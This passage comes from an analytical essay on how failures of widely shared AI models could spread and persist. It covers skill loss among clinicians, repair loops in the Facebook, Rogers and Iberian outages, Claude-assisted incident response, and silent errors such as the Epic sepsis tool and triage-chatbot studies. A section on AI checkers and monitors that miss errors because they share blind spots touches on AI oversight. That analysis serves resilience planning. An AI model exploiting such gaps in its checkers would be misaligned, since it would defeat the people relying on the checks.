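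The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and HMP Global Learning Network reports a margin of error of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), and Sánchez considers this kind of evidence a signal to investigate further.

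A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure than adenoma detection, in 29.7% of examinations before the AI and 30.0% after its removal. Among experienced endoscopists the share fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference well within the range of chance. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on a Japanese study, also describes that study's results as reassuring, although Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve anyway over three years, which could hide a loss.

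Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish result would be a better guide to the first day of an outage, and the Norwegian result to the months that follow.

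Even if AI caused the whole Polish fall, the doctors still found adenomas in about 79% as many patients as before. The loss could be serious for the six patients in every hundred whose adenomas went unseen, but a backup that still works this well has not failed. The danger is greater in work that people stop doing altogether. In colonoscopy, the doctor still steers the instrument and watches the screen while the AI helps. All the Norwegian doctors had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Neither study shows how well someone who had never worked without the AI would do.

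People are also slower than the model. Suppose a model checks 1,200 prescriptions a day for a group of hospitals, and the hospitals' five remaining pharmacists can each check 120. If the model fails, they can check 600 a day, and the backlog grows by 600 a day. If 300 of the daily prescriptions are urgent, the pharmacists can check those first, provided they know which ones they are. If the failed model also did the sorting, they may have to read all 1,200 to find out.

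Ordinary software, which follows fixed rules, has the opposite strengths. A program that calculates a dose from a patient's weight can handle any load a hospital is likely to give it, and it doesn't get out of practice. Ghanem argues that such tools can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they don't share the blind spots that models learn. But they cover little. The dose calculator, for example, can't read a doctor's note about the patient's kidney disease.

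Some services can fall back on a safe state instead of doing the work another way. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. This delayed the trains but put nobody in danger. A water company might hold the chlorine dose at its last safe setting for a few hours. An intensive care unit has no such safe state, because stopping treatment is itself dangerous.

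### Rehearsal and recent experience

One objection to step 3 is that organisations already rehearse for the loss of their computers, and that most worked without these models a few years ago. Much of this is true. Hospitals affected by the CrowdStrike failure switched to their procedures for computer failures that morning. General-purpose models have been in wide use only since about 2023, so most of the people who did the work before are still employed. An emergency centre that adopted a triage model last year has dispatchers who remember how to take a call without it.

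The reply depends on good rehearsals, and the patient-safety organisation ECRI doubts that hospitals' rehearsals are good enough. DHInsights' *Chatbots, cyber shutdowns ranked the highest patient safety risks in 2026* (2026) reports that ECRI ranked hospitals' lack of preparation for a sudden loss of digital systems second on its annual list of technology hazards, after the misuse of AI chatbots. In an outage, clinicians would lose medication histories, laboratory results and treatment plans, and would have to follow unfamiliar procedures during longer shifts. ECRI recommends better recovery plans, staff training, exercises in which managers talk through an outage, and safety drills.

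ECRI's warning concerns all digital systems, including patient records, and most hospitals depend on these systems much more than on any AI model. Its list also reflects where ECRI thinks action matters most, so second place does not mean that such disasters are the second most common. Still, hospitals have had computer outages for decades. If many are unprepared for those, they are unlikely to be well prepared for losing a model they adopted recently.

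Organisations also lose experience of working without AI as staff leave. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and their replacements never learn to work without the model, 59% of staff will have that experience after five years and 35% after ten. Staff numbers may fall too. A dispatch centre that has gone from 40 call handlers to 15 cannot return to its old method, even if all 15 remember it well. The reply is strong for 2026 but gets weaker each year unless organisations pay for training and spare staff that they rarely need.

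Regular practice can stop much of this decline. An emergency centre could run one shift a month without the model, which would train new staff and show how many calls they can handle by hand. A simultaneous failure is harder to rehearse. In a drill, a hospital can send patients to its neighbours, call in agency nurses and switch to another company's model, because no other hospital needs them that day. Testing whether these backups could carry the full load would require a whole region to switch off its main model on the same day, which might put patients at risk.

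## Diagnosing and repairing a failure with tools that depend on the failed model

If the backups fail as well, services have to wait until engineers repair the model. According to step 4 of the catastrophe argument, the repair takes far longer than usual because the engineers' own tools need the model. Large networks that did not run on AI have already had longer outages because their repair tools depended on the failed network. AI developers may be adding to this kind of dependence, since they now use their models to help keep those same models running.

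### The four stages of recovery

Engineers have to detect a failure, diagnose its cause, repair it and restart the service. Anthropic's public notices give a rough idea of how long the stages after detection take. According to *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), engineers were investigating a failure by 16:05 on 16 February, identified the cause by 16:36 and had a fix in place by 16:55, but did not declare the incident over until 19:15. Nearly three quarters of the 190 minutes came after the fix. In a failure a week later, Anthropic found the cause in 13 minutes but took a further 86 to fix it. These figures leave out detection because Anthropic posts the first notice only after someone has noticed the failure.

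Both failures disrupted the API and Claude Code together, as did a 25 February failure that Anthropic resolved in 22 minutes. A programmer at another company who normally investigated faults with Claude Code might therefore have had trouble using it to find out why their company's products had stopped working.

| Stage | How it can need the failed model | How people can do it without the model |
|---|---|---|
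| Detecting | A model reads the alerts and decides which ones a person should see | A fixed rule alerts someone when errors pass a set level |
| Diagnosing | A model searches the records and recent changes for the cause | An engineer searches them |
| Repairing | A model writes the correction | An engineer writes it or restores an earlier version |
| Restarting | A model decides how quickly to let users back | An engineer follows a written sequence and watches the error rate |

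When the model fails, a recovery stage that depends on it may become slower rather than impossible. Suppose detection normally takes 5 minutes, diagnosis 15, repair 20 and restarting 60, for a total of 100 minutes. If diagnosis and repair take four times as long by hand, recovery takes 205 minutes, about twice as long. But if nobody can write the fix without the model, the service stays down, however quick the other stages are.

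### Finding the loop

Suppose one model serves a hospital, a coding assistant and a tool that analyses logs, the records that computers keep of what they do. Engineers use the log tool to find faults in the servers that run the model and the coding assistant to correct them. One night a bad update crashes the servers. The dependencies are:

- The hospital, the log tool and the coding assistant need the model.
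- The model needs the servers.
- The servers need the engineers to repair them.
- The engineers need the log tool and the coding assistant.

The engineers need the two tools to repair the servers, but the tools depend on the model, and the model runs on those servers. The hospital depends on this loop but is not part of it, so a backup for the hospital would protect its patients without helping the engineers.

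Recovery requires at least one way to get from the fault to a working service without using the model. It has to cover all four stages and everything they rely on, such as passwords, telephones and access to the building. An engineer who can read the logs unaided but can't write the correction is not enough, and hiring more engineers who can't write it either wouldn't help.

A developer can use another company's model to repair its own if the other model is still running. If two developers each used the other's model for repairs, either could recover when only its own model failed. If both models failed together, each developer would have to wait for the other to finish its repairs first.

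### Two networks that took their repair tools down with them

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger stopped working around the world. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, puts the outage at more than seven hours in its *Facebook Outage Analysis*. In a statement quoted in Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), Facebook blamed a change to the settings of the routers that carry traffic between its data centres.

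The same routers carried the company's internal traffic. Staff lost their email and messaging, and their digital badges stopped opening office doors. According to Engadget, engineers could not connect to the servers they needed to fix or use many of their usual internal tools for investigating network problems. Facebook had to send people to its data centres, where precautions against intruders slowed the repair by making the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even in person. Once the network was back, Facebook restored its services gradually to avoid a sudden surge in demand.

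The failure at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, lasted longer and affected emergency calls. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traces the failure to a seven-phase upgrade of the company's core network, which carried both its mobile and its fixed-line traffic. Rogers had first rated the work high-risk, but after the early phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating to "Low" for the sixth phase, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory.

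At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, Rogers staff removed a filter from some routers. Routing information flooded the core routers, which had no overload protection and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and a large proportion could not call 9-1-1. Many phones did not switch to a competitor's network for emergency calls because Rogers' radio masts were still working.

The network that Rogers used to manage its equipment ran over the same core, so engineers could not reach the failed routers remotely and Rogers had to send people to the sites. Staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, and the company had to send them competitors' SIM cards so that they could talk to one another.

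The outage officially lasted 26 hours, and engineers spent about 14 of them finding the cause. At first they had no access to the routers' error logs, and because they had made several changes that night, they did not know which one to reverse. They then restored service region by region, limiting how fast phones could reconnect so that millions of them would not overload the network again.

Facebook and Rogers lost access to their own equipment. Losing an AI model would normally be less serious, because engineers would lose help with the work but could still reach the machines. If a log tool stops because its model is down, an engineer can still open the logs. The failure would be more like those two outages at a company where only an AI agent had permission to change the servers.

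### Restarting a power grid from nothing

Power grids have a repair loop too, and grid operators plan for it. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, and they usually take it from the grid. If the whole grid is dead, the stations need the grid and the grid needs the stations. Operators break the loop with a "black start":

1. A few stations that can start on their own begin generating. Hydroelectric plants are often suitable because they need little power to open their gates.
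2. Operators use this electricity to energise nearby lines and start other stations.
3. They reconnect customers in small groups, keeping demand equal to supply, until they have a small working grid, or "island".
4. They bring the islands into step with one another and join them.

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel attributed the blackout to many interacting faults, including poor voltage control. Rising voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more of them. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people lost power, and the final collapse took less than 90 seconds.

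Operators restored the grid by starting islands inside Spain and Portugal and bringing in electricity from France and Morocco. Power Peak Digest reports that eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30. Attempts in Galicia, Toledo, Andalusia and other areas failed, and operators had to supply those areas from neighbouring ones. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some of the units meant for black starts did not start.

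Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that the Spanish grid was meeting 43% of expected demand by 22:00. Portugal's transmission grid was fully working again at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00. The blackout lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain.

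The main grid operators could still talk to one another, but the work slowed because voice systems had failed at some of the local distribution companies and power stations whose help they needed. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and communications that would keep working for at least 24 hours in a blackout without using public telephone networks.

The restart worked because some stations needed nothing from the grid and because France and Morocco still had power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) notes that the rest of Europe's power system had no disturbance except a brief one in a small area of southern France. If one AI model failed in every country, no working copy would be left to help, though other companies' models might still work. For an AI developer, the equivalent of those stations would be logs, written instructions and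 simple commands that work without any model. The failed starts in Spain are a good reason to test these before relying on them.

### When repair stalls

Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, developed a mathematical model of two networks that need each other for repairs, such as power lines and roads. In each network, working sites fail at a constant rate d, and crews repair failed sites at a rate r. If f is the share of sites that have failed, it changes at the rate

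df/dt = d(1 − f) − r f

The first term is new failures among working sites, and the second is repairs. They balance when f = 1/(1 + r/d). If each day 1% of the working sites fail (d) and crews repair 20% of the failed ones (r), f settles at 1/21, or about 5%. A storm can raise f temporarily, but it always returns to that level.

Danziger and Barabási then make the repair rate depend on the other network, which they call recovery coupling:

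r = r₀[1 − α(1 − y)]

Here r₀ is the normal repair rate, y is the share of the other network that works near the failed site, and α (alpha) is the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1. If α is 0, the other network does not affect the repair rate. If α is 1, crews work at half speed when half the nearby roads are open and stop when none are.

When the networks depend on each other in this way, the model can have two stable states. Either both networks work almost normally, or everything has failed and crews can't repair either network because each repair needs the other network to be working. The researchers call this a "catch 22" phase. The networks recover from small shocks, but a large enough one pushes them into the collapsed state, especially if it hits both at once. Restarting a collapsed system is therefore harder than keeping a damaged one going.

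In a simplified version, α is 1 and a network becomes useless for repairs once more than half of its sites have failed, because the remaining ones are cut off from one another. A storm that knocks out 30% of both networks cuts the repair rate from 20% to 14% a day. Crews repair 4.2% of all sites on the first day while 0.7% newly fail, so the networks recover. If the storm knocks out 60% of both, repairs stop and the ordinary daily failures continue until nothing works.

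If α is 0.9, crews can work at a tenth of their normal speed without the other network. After the 60% storm, they repair 1.2% of all sites on the first day while 0.4% newly fail. They get half the sites working in about 16 days, and then repairs speed up. A small capacity for independent repair therefore allows a slow recovery instead of a permanent collapse. For an AI model, α = 1 would mean that nobody could repair it without using it.

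The researchers also looked for recovery coupling in records of more than five million power cuts in the United States in 2019. For most power companies, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of power cuts about 95% of the time. After severe storms, repairs fell short of that proportion, which could have been due to recovery coupling or to a shortage of crews.

To separate the effect of flooded roads on repair times from that of a crew shortage, researchers studied Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded roads around Houston in September 2019. Within ten hours, crews had repaired more than 95% of the faults over 30 km from a flooded road, but only 60% of those within 5 km. A shortage of crews should have slowed repairs across the whole area, so the flooded roads were probably the main cause of the delays.

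This is good evidence that damage to one network slows repairs to another. The permanent collapse comes from the equations, while the Houston data show only delays. The equations also leave out help from unaffected places, such as the electricity Spain received from France.

### Recovery time and reserve time

Whether a slow recovery causes deaths depends on how long services can keep running in the meantime. A 24-hour reserve, like the one ENTSO-E's panel recommended for communications, would have covered Spain's longest power cuts, which lasted 16 hours, and the Facebook outage. The Rogers outage, at 26 hours, would have exceeded it. If Rogers had diagnosed the fault in seven hours instead of 14, and everything else had taken the same time, the outage would have lasted 19 hours, within the reserve.

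A service usually has several reserves, and the one that runs out first limits how long it can run. Suppose a hospital has generator fuel for 72 hours, water for 24 and food for 96. If it loses its electricity, water and deliveries together, it runs out of water after 24 hours, and more fuel wouldn't help. *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency* (2026) simulates recovery after a disaster and finds a similar effect. The simulation gives hospitals priority for electricity and computing, which would restore them to 100% if they needed nothing else. They recover less once it includes their dependence on other facilities.

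Reserves can also run out sooner when many people draw on them at once. During the Iberian blackout, people crowded into shops to buy food and other essentials. A shop with enough stock for three days of normal sales will run out in one if customers buy at three times the usual rate.

The failure of an AI model would not by itself cut off a hospital's electricity or water, so the hospital would rely mainly on its staff to keep running. If pharmacists and nurses can do the model's work for 72 hours by working long shifts, that is the hospital's reserve time. It is ample for an outage like those of February 2026, but would not be enough if recovery took weeks, as it did when Anthropic was tracking down the Claude Code bug.

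### AI developers that use their own models for repairs

Anthropic already depends on Claude to some extent to repair Claude. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk, Alex Palcuie, whose job was to keep Claude running, said he had begun to ask Claude about a problem before looking at his monitoring dashboards. When Claude Opus 4.5 was returning errors on New Year's Eve, he asked Claude to investigate. It traced the errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. It then found about 4,000 accounts that someone had created in the same way and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have taken the errors for an ordinary software bug.

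Claude could help because it was still mostly working. In a complete outage, Palcuie has to fix Claude without its help, which he can do because he still knows how the system works. He said that Claude can't handle incidents alone. For example, Claude's servers save partial calculations to avoid repeating them. When the saved calculations are lost, the extra work looks like a rise in demand on the graphs. Claude keeps concluding that Anthropic needs more servers, and Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times.

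He warned that a new engineer would probably believe the wrong explanation. Ghanem similarly argues that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer an independent check on it. An engineer who always asks Claude first may therefore get less practice at diagnosing a failure alone.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company uses Claude to respond to failures in the system that tests and releases its code. Claude reads the alerts, investigates and posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It wrote the first report in every recent incident that had one. It also drafts fixes, which people review and approve. The engineer who built this setup writes that such a failure used to take an hour to investigate and fix.

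The dependence seems mild. If Claude failed, fixed rules would still trigger the alerts, and engineers would still have their own access to the systems. They could also read Claude's instructions, which are ordinary text files. One is 617 lines long and based on an engineer's usual steps. Losing Claude would probably add an hour or so to a typical incident of this kind. The article promotes a product and may exaggerate how useful Claude is, in which case the delay would be shorter.

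The dependence could grow as Claude writes more of the code. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and the article's author considers AI-assisted testing the only way to keep up. An engineer who could once explain most of a program but can now explain only an eighth of it would take longer to diagnose a fault by hand. But people would write much less new code while the model was down, so they would introduce fewer new faults.

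### Reloading the model

Supporters of the recoverability argument can reply that a model without goals is unusually easy to restore. An outage does not damage its weights, which are a stored file that engineers can load onto working servers again. Fable 5 was shut down for 19 days, and Anthropic had it running on its own products the day after the government lifted its order. Because a developer can copy a model in full, it avoids the years of training a company may need to replace its only expert in an old machine.

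People also broke every real loop described above by hand. Facebook sent staff to its data centres, Rogers borrowed its competitors' networks, and the Iberian grid operators used electricity from abroad and power stations that could start without the grid. All three recovered within little more than a day.

Reloading the weights is a good way to recover from an outage, but it doesn't help if the fault is in the weights. It also requires people who understand the servers and can work on them without the model.

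The record may make repair by hand look more reliable than it is. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), a review of how manufacturers recover from ransomware, suggests that manual procedures may fail when there are too few staff, documents are missing or suppliers are unavailable. It found too few details in public reports to estimate how often this happens. Still, a large network that nobody could ever restart would be well known, so the lack of an example is evidence against the most extreme form of step 4.

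After its outage, Rogers built a separate management network and gave its incident teams backup connections from other companies. An AI developer could similarly keep an older version of its model on separate computers, for its repair staff alone. This would be much cheaper than a backup for all its customers, because it would serve perhaps a few hundred engineers instead of millions of people. Because an older version can have the same fault as the main model, some engineers would also need to practise working without any model.

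## Errors that spread through many deployments before anyone notices

When Rogers' network or the Spanish grid failed, customers knew within minutes because they could not make calls or turn on the lights. If a system gives wrong results that nobody recognises as wrong, nobody starts a repair, however good the repair tools are.

### Why a silent error can do more harm than an outage

When a hospital's model stops working, the staff know they must do its work another way, but if it starts recommending slightly too much of one drug, the screens look normal and pharmacists have no reason to turn to a backup. The recovery curve also stays at 1 if Q measures the share of requests that the model answers.

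A hidden error can do more total harm than an outage, even if it does less harm per day, because it can last much longer. An outage that severely injured 1,000 people a day for three days would injure 3,000, while a dosing error that severely injured 50 a day for 180 days would injure 9,000.

A model's fault can stay hidden because its wrong answers look like right ones. This can happen even if the model has no goals and doesn't conceal its mistakes, and every wrong dose is in the hospital's records. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested how well chatbots judge the urgency of 112 written psychiatric cases. The chatbots underrated 23 emergencies and gave high confidence in all 23, as they did in 95.6% of their ratings overall. Nurses who reviewed only the low-confidence answers would have caught none of the 23.

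### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second model can check the first one's answers but, as with monitors and backups, it helps little if both make the same mistakes. Ghanem expresses the effect as a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other:

share that escapes = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

In the example, the product is 0.1% and the covariance is 0.8%.

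Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.21. Together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the standard formula n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 / 2.89. By the same formula, a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

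The overlap was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base design. Better models may still be the best checkers available because they make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are harder for another good model to catch.

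The Claude Code bug of 2026 is a possible example. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it from Anthropic's staff. After finding it, Anthropic asked two versions of Claude to review the faulty change again. Opus 4.6, one of the models whose work the bug had degraded, missed it, but the newer Opus 4.7 found it. One case isn't enough to tell whether Opus 4.6 had a blind spot or was simply less capable.

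### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate of the harm from a hidden error multiplies four factors:

harm = decisions per day × added error rate × share of errors that are severe × days until corrected

The added error rate counts only mistakes that the alternative would not have made. If doctors get a certain decision wrong 3% of the time and a model gets it wrong 2% of the time, the model does less harm than they would, even if it repeats the same mistakes in every clinic. If an update then raises the model's error rate to 2.1%, the added error rate relative to the earlier version is 0.1 percentage points.

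If a model makes 5 million decisions a day, its added error rate is 0.1%, and 1% of the added errors cause severe harm, it causes 50 severe harms a day. If people take 180 days to correct it, the total is 9,000.

Five million decisions a day is a reasonable assumption. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health, its health advice product, within weeks of its launch. Most of them were probably not making an urgent decision, but if one in eight were, that would be five million urgent decisions a day.

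Even if all 9,000 severe harms were deaths, the total would be slightly below the 10,000 deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic consider too few for a global catastrophe. Reaching their upper figure of 10 million deaths would take about 1,111 times as much harm.

| Factor | Example | Needed if only this factor grows | Needed if all four grow equally (5.8 times each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 5 million | 5.6 billion | 29 million |
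| Added error rate | 0.1% | 111% | 0.58% |
| Share of errors that are severe | 1% | 1,111% | 5.8% |
| Days until corrected | 180 | 200,000 (about 550 years) | 1,040 (2.8 years) |

No single factor could plausibly grow that much. Two of them would have to exceed 100%, and the fault would have to persist for centuries or affect two risky decisions a day for every three people on Earth. The figures in the last column are much less extreme, and each seems possible by itself. Real cases give some idea of how long errors last and how common they are.

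### How long shared faults have lasted

In 2018, Epic released the sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test by Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. The tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%. It also raised alerts for 6,971 patients, only 12% of whom had sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

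Epic's own tests had not revealed the problem. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports Singh's explanation that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The tool therefore partly predicted what clinicians had already recognised, and testing it against the same definition made it look accurate. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

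The study did not measure how many patients the tool harmed, and there may have been few. Doctors treat sepsis without waiting for an alert, so they can still catch cases the tool misses. The tool added little to their care, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The same error rate would be far more dangerous in a hospital that had come to check for sepsis only after an alert.

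The flawed model had been in use for about three years when the Michigan study appeared. At the 50 severe harms a day estimated above, three years of use would result in about 55,000.

The SolarWinds breach shows how long a shared fault can last in ordinary software. SolarWinds sold a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, gives a timeline. Russian intelligence officers entered SolarWinds' systems in September 2019, and from February 2020 they planted hidden code in a file that went into the program's updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received an infected update. In November 2020 the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems, and it later told SolarWinds.

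The infected updates had been circulating since about March, so the fault went unnoticed for at least eight months at thousands of organisations, including US government departments with staff whose job was to look for intruders. To stay hidden, the attackers designed their code to wait about two weeks before contacting them and to disguise its messages as normal traffic. They also exploited only a small number of the customers, so at most organisations nothing had visibly gone wrong.

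The sepsis tool's weakness, which nobody was hiding, lasted even longer. Concealment matters less if nobody is looking.

### How large a shared error can be

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) measured how often a widely used chatbot misjudges emergencies. Doctors wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with findings such as laboratory results. The researchers varied each version in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race and sex or adding a friend who played down the symptoms. They compared the chatbot's 960 responses with the urgency that three doctors had assigned to each case.

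In 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. All 64 responses concerned either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. The chatbot made no such errors in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis.

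So 52% is not a good estimate of how often the chatbot misjudges emergencies in general, but the result is more informative about the pattern of errors. The chatbot gave the same wrong advice to most versions of the asthma patient, so patients with that condition could receive it everywhere while a spot check on strokes found nothing wrong. In one asthma case, the chatbot mentioned in its explanation a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but played it down.

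A safeguard also failed without warning. A crisis line banner appeared in all 16 responses when a patient with suicidal thoughts described only symptoms, but in none when the same patient's message included normal laboratory results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. They gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses in the original format, and in 50% when they answered in their own words. Every free-text answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, which the graders scored as less than an emergency.

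The objection is a good reason to distrust the 52% figure, but it does not show that chatbots triage emergencies safely. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself. In the original format, all eight errors came from the 12 responses to one asthma description, so models from different companies may share a weakness there. The format could also explain those errors, because with another asthma description, three models that usually chose the wrong letter recommended emergency care every time they answered in free text.

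Newer models also make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. A clinic that switched from ChatGPT-5.5 to Grok 4.1 would raise its error rate by 8.6 percentage points, far more than the 0.58% in the table. It is unknown how many errors the models add compared with patients deciding alone, and for some patients they may reduce errors.

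### Errors that outlive the model's correction

As in the land register example, correcting the model leaves the old errors wherever people have saved or acted on its answers.

Some organisations go years without installing a correction. Epic released a revised sepsis tool in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The revised tool scored between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and was better at every site. Yet Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

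An error in a medical record can spread from one document to the next. *AI in Clinical Practice*, a set of slides by Lee, an emergency physician, for an April 2026 workshop at the US National Academies, describes an AI note-taker that leaves out a symptom. A busy doctor signs the note after five seconds, and the omission passes into the patient's problem list and into databases that researchers and managers use. When another AI tool later summarises the record, it treats the earlier note as confirmed history, so a doctor who compares the two documents finds that they agree.

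At the same workshop as Lee, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop the drug, but the AI's note read "Continue tacrolimus," an error that replacing the AI the next day would not correct.

Faulty software persists in the same way. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models, which found security weaknesses in at least 62% of them. The models made broadly the same kinds of mistake. Improving the models does not fix programs that companies already run, so engineers have to find and repair each faulty one. Likewise, removing the infected SolarWinds update was not enough where the attackers had used it to gain other ways in.

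Errors in physical designs are even harder to correct. If a model gives the wrong strength for a steel bracket, builders may install the bracket in hundreds of schools before anyone checks the calculation. Errors can also pass to later models through training data. If thousands of web pages repeat a model's mistake about a drug interaction and a developer trains the next model on them, the new model may make the same mistake even though it has different weights.

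The formula for harm leaves out all of this. In the example, the model makes 900,000 errors in 180 days, and 9,000 of them do severe harm at once. Suppose the other 891,000 stay in patients' records, doctors act on each one once a year, and 1% of those occasions end in severe harm. If doctors also find and correct half of the remaining errors each year, these errors cause about 8,900 severe harms in the first year, half as many in the second, and almost 18,000 in all, about twice the number that occurred at once.

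Hospitals could correct these errors faster by recording which version of a model wrote each entry. Staff could then search for everything the faulty version wrote between two dates. Without that label, they would have to reread every record.

### Whether people would notice in time

Having many different users can help bring a model's faults to light. Complaints from programmers led Anthropic to the Claude Code faults, and a single alert customer exposed the SolarWinds breach to the other 18,000. But programmers see within minutes whether a program works. A patient with asthma who is wrongly told to wait a day, and recovers, never learns that the advice was wrong. If the patient dies, the family may blame the illness.

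Each user also sees only a small part of a shared error. If 10,000 hospitals make the 5 million daily decisions, each makes 500. A typical hospital would see one added error every two days and about one severe harm every 180 days. Its doctors would probably treat that harm as an isolated mistake. The pattern appears only when hospitals pool their reports. If they reported a tenth of the severe harms to one office, it would receive five similar reports a day.

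Outside audits can be quick. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their study 47 days after ChatGPT Health launched. But an audit of 960 responses is poorly suited to finding a small, evenly spread rise in errors. Researchers would need roughly 750,000 test cases for each version to reliably tell an error rate of 5.1% from one of 5.0%, and they would need the right answer to every case.

The added errors are much easier to detect if they all come from one kind of case. Suppose the model always fails on a condition that makes up 0.1% of its decisions. A single test of that condition would reveal the fault, if an auditor thought to include it. But more than a third of hospitals that use AI do not evaluate it for accuracy, according to slides by the researcher Jodyn Platt at the National Academies workshop.

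Deaths are the hardest outcome to overlook, but a small rise would not be noticeable in the totals. About 60 million people die each year, or 165,000 a day, so 50 extra deaths a day would add 0.03%, far less than an ordinary flu season adds. Only someone tracking deaths from the right cause would notice them. If all 50 came from a drug reaction that normally kills ten people a day, deaths from that reaction would rise sixfold.

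The failure in the last column of the table would be much easier to see. It would cause about 9,600 severe harms a day, and if all of them were deaths, the world's death rate would rise by almost 6%. Countries that count deaths weekly would probably notice within a few months. If people took 100 days to notice the rise and another 100 to trace it to the model and correct it, about 1.9 million people would die, well short of 10 million. The four factors are not independent, because the more people an error kills each day, the sooner someone is likely to find it.

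That protection fails if the deaths come years after the decisions. Suppose a model recommends a dose of a common long-term medicine that slowly damages the kidneys, and the first patients die after ten years. At 9,600 severe errors a day, it would have harmed 10 million people in less than three years, long before any deaths appeared in the statistics. Routine blood tests might reveal the damage earlier, and patients could recover if doctors changed the dose in time. The failure could reach 10 million only if one model guided a large share of the world's prescriptions for that medicine and doctors also missed the pattern in the blood tests, perhaps because they used the same model to read the results.

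## How a temporary failure could turn into lasting loss

Engineers can reload a model's weights, but this does not restore what people lost while the model was down or wrong. Every large failure causes some permanent loss, and societies usually absorb it. Step 5 of the catastrophe argument requires losses so large, or so damaging to the means of rebuilding, that the world does not return to its earlier condition for decades. A power-seeking AI might deliberately keep the world in that state, but if the model has no goals, something else would have to make the loss last.

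### Damage that passes between networks

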